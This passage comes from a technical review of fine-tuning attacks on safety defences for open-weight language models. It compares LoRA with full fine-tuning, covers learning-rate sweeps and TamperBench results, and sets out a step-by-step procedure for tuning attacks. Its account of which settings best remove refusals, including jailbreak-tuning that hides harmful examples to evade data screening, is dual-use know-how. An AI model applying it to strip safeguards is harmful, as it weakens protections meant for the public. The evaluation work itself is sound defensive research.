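An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would have judged TAR highly robust. Its accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps. The same evaluator would have judged RepNoise and RMU partly successful and ELM a failure. At five times that rate, all four defended models passed 60%, and TAR needed only a quarter of the available steps.

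None of these four defences kept accuracy below 60% at any of the four higher learning rates. Because the runs stopped soon after 60%, the accuracies above that level are not peaks and cannot show whether any defence lowered the best accuracy an attacker could eventually reach.

The step counts are more informative, and they show that TAR did slow the attack. At a learning rate of 0.000005, attacking TAR took about four times as many steps as attacking the undefended model, and at 0.00003 it took between six and seven times as many. RMU and RepNoise took only a third more steps than the undefended model at 0.000005. But 126 steps with a batch size of 6 is still a tiny amount of training.

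TAR may have held at the lowest learning rate simply because, by a rough calculation, the attack was only a little over halfway to succeeding when training ended. The runs raised the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then lowered it steadily. If this schedule covered all 510 steps, the learning rates up to the point where TAR passed 60% add up to about 0.0005 for the runs that peaked at 0.000005, and about 0.0004 for those that peaked at 0.000008 and 0.00001. This total is a crude limit on how far each weight could have moved. For the runs that peaked at 0.000001, it reaches only 0.00026 by the last step.

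The original TAR tests fit this explanation, since full fine-tuning at a learning rate of about 0.000002 reached 60% within 500 steps. The RMU and RepNoise results don't fit it, because at 0.000005 they passed 60% when the learning rate summed over steps was only about 0.00008, but at the lowest rate three times that sum was not enough to reach 60%. Very small updates may have less effect than their sum suggests, for example because rounding removes some of them.

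The undefended model also rose, from 48% to above 60%, so the training both restored what the defences had removed and taught the models to do better on this kind of question. The defences still failed, but readers need the undefended row to interpret the others.

The useful range of rates also depends on the base model. A rate that breaks every Llama model in the table would have made a model from the Deep Ignorance project look resistant. The project's developers had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data. When Rosati and colleagues tested it, even the unfiltered version did not learn effectively at rates below 0.00001. At 0.00001, the filtered model reached 48% in 510 steps, and at 0.00003 it passed 60% in 126 steps.

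### RepNoise and its re-evaluation

RepNoise was one of the first defences to come with an explicit statement about learning rates. It pushed harmful representations towards noise at every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that earlier layers would pass nothing useful about a harmful request to later ones. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the model harmful behaviour almost from scratch.

The original results seemed to support this. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. The main tests used learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008, and the developers acknowledged that high rates could still break the defence.

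Stating this caveat is honest and more useful than omitting it, but the limitation is a large one, because anyone who has the weights can choose the learning rate. An upper limit on the rate is natural only if the undefended model also collapses there. If the undefended model still trains normally at a higher rate, an attacker can use that rate, and the defence has failed at a learning rate that matters in practice.

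Qi and colleagues found that the defence could also fail without any increase in the learning rate. They repeated the original attacks on datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, using five random orders of the training data. The original code kept the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next token, so rerunning it gave the same result every time.

The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, and turning the shuffling off reproduced them. They were correct, but they described one of many possible runs. The worst run nearly matched the undefended model at two learning rates, 0.00006 and 0.00008. The original tests included both, so the developers' caveat about high rates does not cover this failure.

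As with TAR, the attacks became more successful and more consistent when Qi and colleagues switched to the standard Hugging Face trainer, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The nominal settings stayed the same, but details such as which tokens counted towards the loss differed slightly.

So two attacks with the same learning rate, dataset and model can differ in strength because of the software that runs them. The effect of changing the trainer is harder to interpret than the effect of shuffling, because several small details changed at once. Which detail was responsible hardly matters to a defender, since an attacker is at least as likely to use a popular trainer as the code that a defence's developers wrote for their own experiments.

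RepNoise also shows that whether a learning rate is high or low depends on the training setup. In the relearning tests on Llama 3 models, full fine-tuning diverged at rates above 0.00003. That was the lowest of the three rates in the original RepNoise tests, where a rate more than twice as high still produced effective attacks on Llama 2. The two sets of tests used different models, data and batch sizes, each of which can change the effect of a given learning rate.

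### Antibody and the undefended control

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, describe a defence for fine-tuning services that acts at two points:

- Before release, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests and places it in a flat region of the harmful loss, where harmful examples produce only small gradients.
- During the customer's fine-tuning, the provider compares how likely the model finds each target answer with how likely it finds a generic refusal. Examples for which the model leans towards refusing get little weight in the update.

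In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and most were grade-school maths problems. After fine-tuning, the protected Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 1.24% of the test questions. This looks close to perfect, and the stated learning rate of 0.00001 breaks many models under full fine-tuning.

But the attack used LoRA with r = 32 and α = 4. At that rate, the first-step formula gives a weight change of about 0.00000006 for a new adapter with these settings. The LoRA attackers on TAR began with a change about 23 times as large, even though their lower learning rate was only twice as high. Full fine-tuning at 0.00001 would begin with a change 157 times as large as this attack's.

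This calculation assumes that B starts at zero, which may not be true here. The provider also used LoRA for the safety training before release. Nguyen and colleagues describe merging that adapter and starting a new one only for Vaccine, one of the other defences in the comparison. If the attack on Antibody continued to train the existing adapter, B was already nonzero and the first step was larger than the formula gives. The attack also runs for about 1,250 steps (twenty passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 16), which is enough to make some progress even after small first steps.

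In the undefended control, Llama-2-7B with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.94% of the questions after the same attack, compared with 2.05% when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. The attack clearly works, and Antibody blocked nearly all of its effect. But the attack is fairly weak, since more than three quarters of the undefended model's answers were still harmless. The undefended model in BECON's service test gave harmful answers at almost the same rate, 23.9%, so that result probably calls for similar caution.

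The control did worse with other kinds of customer data:

| Customer's task | Undefended, harmful answers | Antibody, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 23.94% | 1.24% |
| Classifying news | 34.57% | 1.24% |
| Classifying sentiment | 36.29% | 1.48% |
| Following general instructions | 39.48% | 24.18% |

Antibody's protection was much weaker on the last task, which used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, and only one seed. The longer training may be the reason, but the type of data also changed. On the maths task, harmful answers stayed below 10% with Antibody even after 100 passes.

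Results for Booster, the earlier defence that penalises falls in the harmful loss, suggest that the standard attack sits on the steep left side of the success curve. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the customer's dataset while keeping 20% of it harmful. Booster allowed 1.62% harmful answers with 500 examples, 9.06% with 1,000, 31.76% with 1,500 and 44.49% with 2,500. More data meant more steps and more harmful examples, so the steps alone may not explain the rise. Still, a test at 500 examples would have made Booster look almost as good as Antibody does at 1,000.

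The provider's safety training is further evidence that an adapter of this shape can train well at much higher learning rates than the attacker's. It used the same rank, α and number of passes as the attack, but a learning rate of 0.0005, which is 50 times the attacker's.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the attack's learning rate for Antibody and Booster. As the rate increased, harmful answers rose quickly for Booster and began to rise significantly for Antibody at 0.0001. The paper lists weakness against large learning rates as a limitation of the method. But 0.0001 is not very large with α = 4. It gives the same initial speed of learning as a rate of 0.0000125 with α = 32, which is lower than either rate the LoRA attackers used against TAR.

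The published sweep does not include the undefended model, so it cannot show how much of Antibody's advantage remains at a learning rate of 0.0001. Antibody may still provide valuable protection at that rate if the undefended model gives harmful answers to nearly every question, but the rate is irrelevant to a real service if the undefended model has collapsed.

The main result still holds. The provider chooses the learning rate, and a provider who trains exactly as in the experiment can expect a large benefit from the defence on tasks like these. But under Booster, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 13.3% to 19.9% as the dataset grew from 500 examples to 2,500, so there was still accuracy to gain from more training. A provider who raised the learning rate or trained for longer to give customers better models would be moving towards the settings where the defence is weaker.

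The result is even less informative about open-weight models. Antibody's weighting of the customer's examples works only while the provider runs the training. With the flat region alone, 13.02% of the answers were harmful. Adding the weighting reduced this to 4.44%, and adding a final term that trains the model to keep refusing after a small harmful update reduced it to 1.24%. Someone training a downloaded copy would leave out the weighting and could choose any learning rate, rank and α.

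## What remains of the gap when every attacker is tuned

Most of the comparisons so far gave LoRA and full fine-tuning the same learning rate, or used untuned settings. Hossain and colleagues made a fairer comparison in TamperBench by searching for the most damaging settings separately for each fine-tuning attack on each of their 21 models, so each attack could use the learning rate that suited it.

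### Forty trials per attack

The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen had no special protection, and five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by the defences' developers. Each model faced nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on data that was at least partly harmful. Two more fine-tuned it on harmless text from books to simulate an accident, one using LoRA and the other full fine-tuning. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

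The researchers ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. They varied the learning rate (from 0.000001 to 0.001), training length, batch size, schedule and prompt format, and for LoRA also the rank (from 8 to 64). They used a search program, Optuna, to choose settings for later trials based on the results of earlier ones.

The range of learning rates spans a factor of 1,000, which is wide enough for both LoRA and full fine-tuning even if LoRA's best rate is ten times higher. The range probably suits full fine-tuning a little less well. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests on Llama 3, full fine-tuning diverged at learning rates above 0.00003, and about half of the range lies above that on the search's logarithmic scale. Optuna can learn to avoid such rates, but only after using some trials on them.

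After the trials, the researchers kept the run with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that met the 10% utility constraint. Optuna maximised only harmfulness, so the constraint did not guide its search. If the most harmful settings for a model also damage it badly, many of its 40 trials may be ineligible, which leaves fewer attacks to choose from.

The constraint is also noisy, because the researchers measured MMLU-Pro accuracy on only 140 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% relative loss is about six questions, so a run near the limit can pass or fail by chance.

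### Nearly equal averages

The table gives the mean scores over all 21 models for the six attacks with harmful data. Competing objectives, backdoor and style modulation are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which hides a few harmful examples among harmless ones to get past a provider's data screening.

| Attack | Operator | Training data | Mean StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | LoRA | 2% harmful | 0.84 |
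| Harmful fine-tuning | Full | All harmful | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | LoRA | All harmful | 0.81 |
| Backdoor | LoRA | 2% harmful | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Full | All harmful, in French | 0.76 |
| Style modulation | LoRA | 2% harmful | 0.76 |

With openly harmful English data, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 0.01. For these models as a group, the choice between the two methods hardly mattered once each was tuned separately.

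The data mattered more. Among the LoRA attacks, the mean ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, and under full fine-tuning, switching from English to French data coincided with a drop of 0.06. The attacks also used different numbers of examples, so the wording of the data may not explain all of these differences. On Qwen3-8B, LoRA scored 0.81 with openly harmful data and 0.89 with the competing-objectives data. LoRA with competing-objectives data was the most harmful of the nine attacks on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who tuned both operators but used only openly harmful data would have missed the worst case on most of the models.

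However, two attacks with similar average scores can still differ widely on a single defence. Suppose LoRA scored 0.3 higher than full fine-tuning on one defended model, enough to change the conclusion about that defence. If full fine-tuning scored 0.025 higher on each of the other 20 models, its average would still be about 0.01 higher than LoRA's.

The averages also mostly describe models that offered little resistance. Every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. When nearly every attack succeeds, the operators' results can't differ much. A gap is more likely on a model whose defence partly works, and only five of the 21 models had a defence.

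The benchmark also cannot show what caused the gap on TAR's biosecurity model, because it measures compliance with harmful requests, not recovered knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues' results suggest that most of that gap came from the attackers' settings, although they did not run a proper sweep for either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The gap was as wide as 43 percentage points at matched learning rates, but only seven points between the best LoRA attacker and the best full fine-tuning attacker, which used a much lower rate.

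Two larger models were at least as easy to attack with LoRA as the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. After 30 trials each, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen model, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. Hossain and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning on the larger models, so it is an open question whether LoRA and full fine-tuning remain about equally effective at that size.

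Final scores also don't show how many steps an attack took. One operator may need 50 steps and another 500 to produce equally harmful models. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, tracks safety and ability throughout the attack and combines them into a single measure, the tamper resistance integral. Such a measure could show whether a defence slows one operator more than another.

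### The effect of the utility constraint

Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses scores about 10%. Unconstrained full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%, removing more than four fifths of its advantage over guessing. In the unconstrained search with French data, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 22 percentage points.

StrongREJECT does not fully detect this kind of damage, because a badly damaged model may still write confident, detailed answers that are wrong. Without the constraint, one operator could look stronger than another only because it leads to more of these answers.

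A low score can also reflect a weak model rather than a resistant one. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.69, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B-Base. They refused at similar rates, 15% and 12% respectively. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

This makes TAR's result in the same benchmark harder to interpret. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five published defended models. But the defence had already reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 27 percentage points, and only about eight of those points came from answers in the wrong format.

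TAR probably did more than make the model less capable. In an earlier version of the experiments, the TAR model still refused 32% of harmful requests on average after being attacked, compared with 15% for the undefended model. So some of the refusal training survived, but a developer would have to give up a lot of general ability for this benefit.

### Defences under weak and strong attacks

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used each defence with its developers' recommended settings where possible, then attacked all 21 defended models with the same kind of search.

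None of the seven defences resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average scores after malicious attacks for four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) were within 0.04 of those for the undefended models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. Even so, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. The utility constraint means very little here, because ten per cent of a score of 0.08 is about one question out of 140, and the models were already doing no better than guessing.

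These failures could have come from faulty copies of the defences, so the researchers reran some of the tests from the original papers. Their version of T-Vaccine held harmful answers to 7% in a test where its developers had reported 15%. SDD protected against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, as its developers had found, although the researchers had to raise the learning rate used to train the defence. These defences failed when the attacks were stronger than the ones their developers had chosen.

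A second experiment compared weak and strong attacks directly. The weakened attack used LoRA for at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. The researchers took three steps:

1. Search for the most damaging weakened attack on each undefended model.
2. Hold that attack fixed and search for the defence settings that resist it best.
3. Attack the resulting model again, with new searches for both the weakened attack and the strong LoRA attack.

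Tuning the defences this way helped against the weakened attack. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The score for a simplified version of TAR fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the model also lost less general ability with the tuned defence than with the default settings.

The third step makes the Booster result more convincing because a new search over weakened attacks did not break it either. If the researchers had reused the attack from the second step, the score of 0.07 could have meant only that Booster was fitted to one configuration. A developer could fairly claim that this model resists LoRA attacks within that budget.

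Under the strong LoRA attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82, whether or not the researchers had tuned the defence. On Qwen3-8B, the scores of 0.07 and at least 0.82 both came from LoRA attacks, so the difference was due entirely to the data, the length of training and the other settings. That difference is much larger than any gap between operators in the benchmark's averages.

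The weakened attack had no full fine-tuning counterpart. That comparison would have been useful, because LoRA and full fine-tuning seem most likely to differ when a defence is partly successful and the attacker has a tight budget. With only 64 steps, an attacker whose updates start small has little time to catch up.

The ranking of defences can also change between versions of the same benchmark. The earlier version of the paper named CRL, then called Triplet, as the leading defence. With a different judge, the CRL model averaged 0.52 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. In the later version, published at the KDD conference in 2026, both averaged 0.85. The change of judge can't fully explain this, because under the main judge in the earlier version, the CRL model also refused 38% of requests after attack, compared with 15% for the undefended model. A systematic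 search is a large improvement on a single attack, but its result for a particular defence still depends on how the researchers implement and score it.

Even the strong attacks could have been stronger. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 LoRA trials with 64 harmful examples, and the best scored about 0.63 on the earlier judge. Allowing two more optimisers did not help, but using 3,000 examples raised the best score to about 0.70. More data might have changed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in either direction, since full fine-tuning has more capacity to use it.

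### Short attacks without a sweep

Experiments by Che and colleagues show the uses and limits of fixed attacks for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers used both methods, with settings chosen in advance, to fine-tune 65 models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge. Eight checkpoints came from each of eight unlearning methods, and the remaining model was a published TAR model. Each attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

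A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 examples raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. This is further evidence that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differed in how well they worked on the same models. When the researchers grouped attacks by how similarly they performed across the models, these two differed considerably even from each other. Together they made a strong test. For each model, the researchers compared the more successful of the two with the best of five prompt-only attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

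The comparison was repeated on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Every model was vulnerable to attacks on its weights or internal activations, and fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than changing the prompt.

Because these attacks used fixed settings, a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could reflect either the unlearning method or a poor learning rate for one of the attacks. A learning rate that is too low is especially hard to make up for in a 16-step run. Taking the better of the two results reduces this error but does not identify the cause of the difference.

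Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks in this study raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. But when Rosati and colleagues swept the learning rate, full fine-tuning needed at least 66 steps to bring a TAR model past 60%, even at the best rates. The two studies used different data and batch sizes, but 16 steps was probably too few for either LoRA or full fine-tuning to succeed. Sweeping the learning rate without also allowing more steps might not have helped much.

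### Knowledge that the model never learned

A model that has unlearned a subject usually retains much of the knowledge, so an attacker has little to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep biosecurity knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering documents out of its pretraining data.

Their filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a collection of biosecurity papers. The stronger version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A weaker version added a classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

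O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model with two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. All four went through the biosecurity papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected by circuit breaking, a defence applied after the main training that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences.

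Fine-tuning the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

It is hard to tell how much the operator mattered, because the published curves show the mean and standard deviation of all four runs together. But with two runs per operator, the LoRA and full fine-tuning averages can differ by at most twice that standard deviation. A narrow band around the curve rules out a large gap, at least at the settings tested.

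But all four runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, which was probably too low for LoRA. This matters less over 10,000 steps than over 16, since small updates have time to add up. A learning-rate sweep might still have produced a stronger attack with LoRA, full fine-tuning or both.

When a defence removes knowledge by filtering the training data, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably matters for different reasons. The steep loss and abrupt first steps that spoiled some attacks on TAR should matter less, because filtering isn't designed to disrupt fine-tuning and the attacks run much longer. Capacity should matter more, because the attacker now has to teach the model the subject.

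A rough calculation suggests that LoRA could lack the capacity to memorise all the data. The 305 million training tokens come from two passes, so about 150 million are distinct, and memorising them at one bit per token would take about 150 million bits. Rank-16 adapters on all the matrices of a model this size can store roughly 100 million bits, and rank-64 adapters about four times as much. An attacker doesn't need to memorise every sentence to answer questions about the subject, so even rank 16 may be enough. Still, a LoRA-only test at low rank would be weaker evidence of robustness for a filtered model than for a model that merely refuses.

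The attacker's data seems to matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests, which used biosecurity questions instead of papers, a filtered model from this project passed 60% accuracy in only 126 steps. The resistance over 10,000 steps therefore looks much less general.

However, some of that accuracy may not reflect real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, far above chance. Training on questions from the same benchmark could teach a model such shortcuts. To limit this in their own tests, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Repeating the 126-step attack with these stricter tests would help show how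 much biology the model had learned.

Good data may also be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and producing truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the difficulty of getting data is a better barrier than computing power, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more. That seems right, though nobody knows how much data an attacker would need for a real weapons project.

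Filtering also protects less well against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. The researchers tested another team's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. TamperBench's results are therefore a better guide for defences that rely on refusal.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The filtered models answered biosecurity questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No model in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with supplying the information in the prompt.

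## How to tune each attacker fairly

TamperBench tuned LoRA and full fine-tuning separately, and the average difference between them almost disappeared. An evaluator with a single defence to test can follow the same principle on a smaller scale:

1. Choose the update operators from the threat model, the description of what the attacker can do.
2. Give each operator its own range of learning rates.
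3. Sweep the undefended control.
4. Sweep the defended model afresh, with the same number of trials.
5. Extend any range whose best value lies at its end.
6. Rerun the strongest attacks with new random seeds and score them on new prompts.

### Choosing the operators

If a provider trains customers' models only with LoRA, the evaluator needs to sweep only LoRA. If the weights are published, the attacker can use any fine-tuning method, so the evaluator should run at least LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the defence changes only some layers, the evaluator should also test an attack that trains only the others. A linear probe is mainly useful to check whether the model's features still contain knowledge that the defender meant to remove.

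LoRA is the natural attack to run first because it needs far less memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores every weight, its gradient and two running averages. With 2 bytes each for the weight and gradient and 4 bytes for each average, this takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. For the same model, LoRA needs 16 GB for the frozen weights and less than 1 GB more for rank-16 adapters. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results. Someone with one ordinary graphics card is therefore much more likely to use LoRA.

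If a LoRA attack breaks a defence for open weights, the evaluator can stop, because the claim of protection is already false. If it fails, full fine-tuning may still succeed, because it can make changes that LoRA can't. A developer who wants to claim protection therefore needs to run the full fine-tuning sweep too. Full fine-tuning alone isn't enough either, as the TAR results showed.

### The control first, then a fresh sweep

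The sweep of the undefended control shows whether the attacks work at all. It also exposes bugs in the training code that could be mistaken for resistance, and its worst-case score is the baseline for judging the defence.

Running only the control's most damaging configuration on the defended model saves money, but it overstates the robustness of any defence that only shifts the attacker's best learning rate, as SpecDef seemed to do in the painting-style test.

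The following example uses invented numbers. A defended model has a harmfulness score of 0.05 and a utility of 0.50 before any attack. With a 10% utility constraint, a successful attack must leave utility at 0.45 or more. The evaluator tries five learning rates for each operator.

| Learning rate | LoRA: harmfulness | LoRA: utility | Full: harmfulness | Full: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.50 |
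| 0.000003 | – | – | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.00003 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.0003 | 0.74 | 0.47 | – | – |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.31 | – | – |

An evaluator who used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods would report 0.71 for full fine-tuning and 0.12 for LoRA, and might conclude that the defence stops LoRA. An evaluator who used 0.0001 for both would conclude the opposite, because full fine-tuning ruins the model at that rate while LoRA reaches 0.66. With separate tuning, the best valid scores are 0.77 for full fine-tuning and 0.74 for LoRA. LoRA's score of 0.81 is not valid because that attack reduced the model's ability too much.

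Suppose instead that LoRA did the most damage in the control's sweep at a learning rate of 0.00003, with a harmfulness score of 0.78. Reusing that rate on the defended model gives 0.31, so the defence appears to cut harmfulness by 0.47. The fresh sweep on the defended model reaches 0.74, so the real reduction is 0.04.

The fresh sweep on the defended model should include the control's best configuration, so that it can't do worse than reusing that configuration. Both models should get the same number of trials, because a longer search tends to find a stronger attack on any model.

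### The edge rule

If the most damaging learning rate is the highest or lowest one tested, the evaluator should extend the range in that direction until the attack does worse. In the invented example, the best rate for each operator falls inside the tested range, since the attack violates the utility constraint one step above it and is less harmful one step below. BECON's full fine-tuning sweep stopped too low, because harmful answers were still rising at its highest learning rate.

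The rule also applies to other numerical settings, including training length. Hossain and colleagues allowed attacks of up to 1,024 steps, longer than in the papers that introduced those attacks, because some models learned slowly at the chosen learning rate. Training length differs from the learning rate in that the threat model may cap it. If a claim covers only 500 steps and the best attack used all 500, the evaluator can stop extending the training, but readers should know that the limit held the attacker back.

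If neighbouring learning rates in the grid differ by a factor of ten, the best one may fall between two poor ones and be missed. A factor of about three is a reasonable start, with a few extra rates around the best. When a search program picks rates from a continuous range, the evaluator should check whether the strongest trials cluster near one end.

### What to hold equal

Giving two attackers "the same budget" can mean several things, and each answers a different question.

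| Held equal | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Which operator does more harm in a given number of updates? | A step can cost very different amounts |
| Tokens | Which makes better use of scarce attack data? | Ignores the cost of training |
| Compute | Which does more harm for the same money? | Ignores whether the attack fits on the machine |
| Memory | Which attacks can this hardware run at all? | Says nothing about how long they take |
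| Trials | Which does more harm after the same number of attempts at tuning? | Depends on the ranges searched |

Giving every attacker the same number of steps suits a defence whose claim is about steps, as TAR's is. But two attacks of 1,000 steps can differ almost sixfold in computation. Qi and colleagues estimated that 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning on TAR took 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations with a batch size of 32 and 8.9 × 10¹⁷ with a batch size of 64. The estimate rose to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for training on the retain set instead, also with a batch size of 64, probably because its texts are longer.

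Whether to match attackers on steps or on compute matters less when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. On TAR, LoRA uses about 20% less compute per step, which would allow only about 25% more steps, so the two kinds of comparison would usually agree. LoRA and full fine-tuning differ much more in memory use.

Giving each attacker the same number of trials may not be fair. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that two methods can have different settings to search, that a trial of one may take far more compute than a trial of the other, and that people know from experience where to look for a familiar method's best settings. LoRA has more settings than full fine-tuning, including its rank, α and target modules, so 40 trials cover its combinations more thinly. However, good values for most of these settings are well known.

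Which method does better can also depend on the search budget. *Show Your Work* compared two ways of using ELMo, an early language model, to classify film reviews. One trained a classifier on ELMo's frozen features, and the other also fine-tuned ELMo. With a budget of between about six hours and a day, the frozen features did better, as an earlier study had found. With ten days, fine-tuning did better. A comparison between a linear probe and full fine-tuning could easily reverse in the same way, so an evaluator should compare attackers at several budgets.

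Unequal tuning budgets don't always invalidate a comparison. If LoRA does more harm after 20 trials than full fine-tuning does after 40, giving LoRA more trials can't reverse the result. If full fine-tuning does more harm with its 40 trials, the reason may be either the method or the larger budget.

### The other settings

The learning rate usually deserves the most trials, but other settings have changed results too.

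| Setting | Evidence so far | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up and schedule | A longer warm-up and a later decline made full fine-tuning reliable against TAR | Include both abrupt and gentle starts |
| Trainer | A standard trainer strengthened attacks on TAR and RepNoise | Use a widely used one |
| Batch size | Large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning | Try a small and a large one |
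| Rank | Matters little for small attacks, more when there is a lot to learn | Try a low and a high one |
| Alpha | Acts partly like the learning rate, and studies disagree on the best value | Fix it, report it and sweep the rate |
| Target modules | Adapters on attention alone learned less than adapters on the MLPs | Adapt all the matrices |
| Optimiser | Two alternatives to AdamW gave no stronger attacks in TamperBench | Start with AdamW |
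| Prompt format | Can affect how well an attack works | Include more than one |

Papers rarely describe the trainer in detail, so it is easy to overlook. Qi and colleagues found that the original RepNoise code computed the attacker's loss on every token, including the question and the padding, the filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long, so part of the attack went into learning to predict filler. Their replacement computed the loss only on the answers. They didn't test this change by itself, but it may partly explain why their attacks worked better.

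Evaluators usually tune an attacker with random search because trying every combination of settings is impractical. Five values for each of six settings give 15,625 configurations. In random search, the evaluator sets a range for each setting and draws a random value from every range for each trial, sampling the learning rate on a logarithmic scale.

Adding a setting to the search still has a drawback, because it spreads the same trials over more possibilities. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) tested this on DeBERTaV3, a small language model, by comparing searches that varied the number of epochs with searches that kept the default of three. At equal compute, it found weak evidence that keeping the default was better. An evaluator with few trials should probably use them to tune the learning rate, the training length and the warm-up, and vary other settings only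 if the defence gives a reason to.

### How many seeds

An attacker can repeat an unreliable attack until it works. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 67%. An evaluator must therefore decide what to conclude when every run fails.

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

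p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five failures are weak evidence of robustness because they are compatible with a 45% success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made five new attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running 59 seeds for every configuration is impractical and unnecessary. It makes more sense to run each configuration once, then use the remaining runs to repeat the few most damaging ones for each operator. This can miss a damaging configuration whose only run happened to do little damage. Drawing a new seed for every trial reduces that risk, because neighbouring configurations are then less likely to all do badly by chance.

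### The best of forty

An evaluator who runs a sweep keeps the highest score, which can be high by luck. Suppose 40 configurations are equally good, and each would lead the model to answer 50% of harmful requests. If the evaluator tests each one on 100 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 40 will be about 61% on average. Rerunning that configuration would give 50% on average.

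How much this matters depends on the source of the luck. If a favourable seed produced a model that really is more harmful, the attacker can keep that model. The high score then belongs in the worst case, although it overstates what the configuration usually achieves. If the model merely did well on those 100 prompts, or the judge scored it generously, the score overstates how harmful the model is.

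The evaluator can run two further tests to separate how harmful one attacked model is from what its configuration typically produces. Scoring the same model on new prompts measures that model's harmfulness and gives the better estimate of the worst case. Repeating the training with new seeds shows the configuration's typical result and how often a defender should expect the worst case.

Utility also needs to be measured on new questions to check whether the model has kept its abilities, because a search for the highest harmfulness tends to select runs that passed the utility constraint by luck.

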